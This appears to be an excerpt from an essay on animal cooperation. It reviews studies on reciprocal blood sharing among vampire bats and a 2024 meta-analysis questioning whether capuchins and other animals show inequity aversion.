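Common vampire bats sometimes regurgitate blood for roost-mates that have failed to feed. According to *foraging vampire bats can expect big meals or none at all* (2015), a post on a bat-research blog, about 7 percent of 340 adults and 33 percent of 258 bats under two years old failed to feed on a given night. The 18 percent in the introduction matches the average over both groups, so it understates how often young bats go hungry. If one night's luck doesn't affect the next, a young bat will fail on any two nights in a row about one time in nine, and an adult about one time in 200. Even an adult is likely to need help at some point in a life that can last 16 years.

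*Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* (Wilkinson, 1984), the first major study, found that sharing among wild bats depended equally on how closely they were related and on how much opportunity they had to repay each other. This doesn't show that they did repay each other. According to a later review, *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013), 70 percent of the 110 donations that Wilkinson observed in the wild were from mothers to their pups. Of the 21 other donations for which he knew how the bats were related and how often they roosted together, 16 were between close relatives and only one was between unrelated bats. He also kept nine bats in captivity, all but two of them unrelated, and deprived one at a time of food. On six occasions, a hungry bat could have received blood from an unrelated bat it had fed before, and on four of them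 it did. This was more than chance would predict, but six occasions are too few to be strong evidence.

Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, resolved some of the ambiguity with a larger captive experiment. Their bats had lived together for years, so differences in familiarity couldn't explain who fed whom. Over two years, they fasted 20 bats and recorded 204 donations. The best predictor of how much one bat gave another was how much the other had given it. Relatedness no longer predicted donations once they controlled for other factors, and 64 percent of the pairs that shared were unrelated, close to the 67 percent expected if bats showed no preference for relatives. Donors usually started the feeding, so begging bats probably weren't pestering them into it.

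The total a partner had given over the whole two years predicted donations better than what it had given recently, so the bats weren't trading meal for meal. A hungry bat also got blood from four donors on average, which looks more like several small contributions than an equal split between two partners.

In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats* (2020), Carter, Farine and colleagues brought together 27 adult females from two distant sites and repeatedly fasted individual bats over 15 months to see how strangers begin to share food. Strangers usually groomed each other first. As a bat groomed a stranger more often, the stranger became more likely to feed it, and the grooming stopped increasing after the first donation. A bat gives up little by grooming but loses food by regurgitating blood, so the bats may have tested their partners before risking a meal. Feeding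 went both ways in 13 new pairs, compared with the 4.6 expected if giving were random.

The bats' alternatives also mattered. In pairs or small groups, where at least one bat had no familiar partner, strangers that eventually shared food began doing so after 18 days on average. In a large mixed group that included old roost-mates, the average was 232 days. Likewise, in models of partner choice, a better outside option makes any particular partner less important.

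Pseudo-reciprocity could also explain these results. A bat might benefit from keeping a roost-mate alive if that roost-mate helps to keep the pups warm or gives away the location of prey. *Game theory in biology* describes the debate as unsettled and cites a review that found that firm evidence of reciprocity in animals is rare. But a bat that only wanted useful roost-mates alive would have no obvious reason to prefer those that had fed it before, or to wait for months of grooming. Mazzolini and Celani's memoryless players would feed a stranger as readily as an old partner if they depended equally on both.

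The most informative experiment would stop a bat from repaying its donors and test whether they gave it less afterwards. Carter and Wilkinson noted in 2013 that this test was missing, and Carter and colleagues were still calling for it in 2020. Carter and Wilkinson (2015) came close in *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats*. They fasted 14 females and prevented some of their past donors from feeding them. The females got less food than when the researchers held back a control bat, so other donors didn't fully make up for a missing one. Females that had fed more unrelated bats in earlier years had more donors and received more food during this period.

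This suggests that feeding several unrelated bats works as insurance against losing a partner. But the researchers didn't decide which females had been generous, and a healthy or sociable bat might both give and receive more. They also measured what happened to the hungry bats, not whether donors stopped feeding partners that had failed to repay. Bats may share food to maintain lasting relationships, in which past treatment matters over months or years. The evidence so far fits this explanation better than a strict exchange of meals or a rule that ignores past treatment.

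### Monkeys that refuse cucumber

Bats may share food without caring about inequality, but other animals seem to protest when a partner gets more. In an experiment published in 2003, Brosnan and de Waal trained capuchin monkeys to trade a token for a piece of cucumber. When the neighbouring monkey got a grape instead, some monkeys refused to trade or threw the cucumber at the experimenter. Brosnan and de Waal took this as evidence of disadvantageous inequity aversion. Later studies reported similar reactions in chimpanzees, crows and other species.

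A monkey may refuse cucumber because its neighbour has a grape, or because it has seen a grape and wants one. Brosnan and de Waal's monkeys also often refused when the experimenter put the better food in an empty cage. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) compared the two explanations in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, using original data from 23 studies. The data included 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species, in tasks where an animal could accept or refuse what it was offered.

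The odds of a refusal were about 1.3 times as high when a partner got better treatment, but this difference could be due to chance. The odds were about 1.7 times as high when a better reward was visible, whether or not a partner received it, and this effect was statistically significant. When Ritov and colleagues looked only at trials with a better reward visible, giving it to a partner did not change the estimated odds of a refusal.

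This is strong evidence against a large, general effect, but a smaller one is still possible. The uncertainty in the last comparison ranges from odds about a third lower to odds about 40 percent higher when a partner got the reward. For capuchins alone, the estimated odds were 39 percent higher, but that estimate came from only 30 monkeys and was far from statistically significant. An average over many species also can't rule out inequity aversion in one of them. Ritov and colleagues couldn't get data from seven eligible studies, though only one of those had reported inequity aversion. They left out dog experiments, which often report inequity aversion, because those usually count how many times a dog obeys before it gives up.

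Researchers who think that animals respond to inequity have argued that the reaction depends on the conditions. Animals may need to have lived together for a long time, to sit side by side or to be hungry enough, and the gap between the rewards may need to be the right size. Ritov and colleagues accept that such conditions could matter, but reply that hunger and the size of the gap should also affect simple disappointment, which did appear in the data. Similar experiments with people, by contrast, have found that a partner's better treatment has an effect beyond disappointment.

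In their work with children, McAuliffe and colleagues had pointed out a more basic problem with the usual animal task. The partner normally keeps its grape whatever the other monkey does, so a monkey that throws away its cucumber makes the inequality worse, like a person who rejects an offer in the impunity game. Refusals could show that an animal is angry or disappointed, but not that it would give up food to narrow a gap. Testing that requires a task in which refusing also takes away the partner's food, as pulling the red handle does in the children's game. One of the 23 studies gave six capuchins one button to accept a division of food and another to reject it, and found no sign of inequity aversion.
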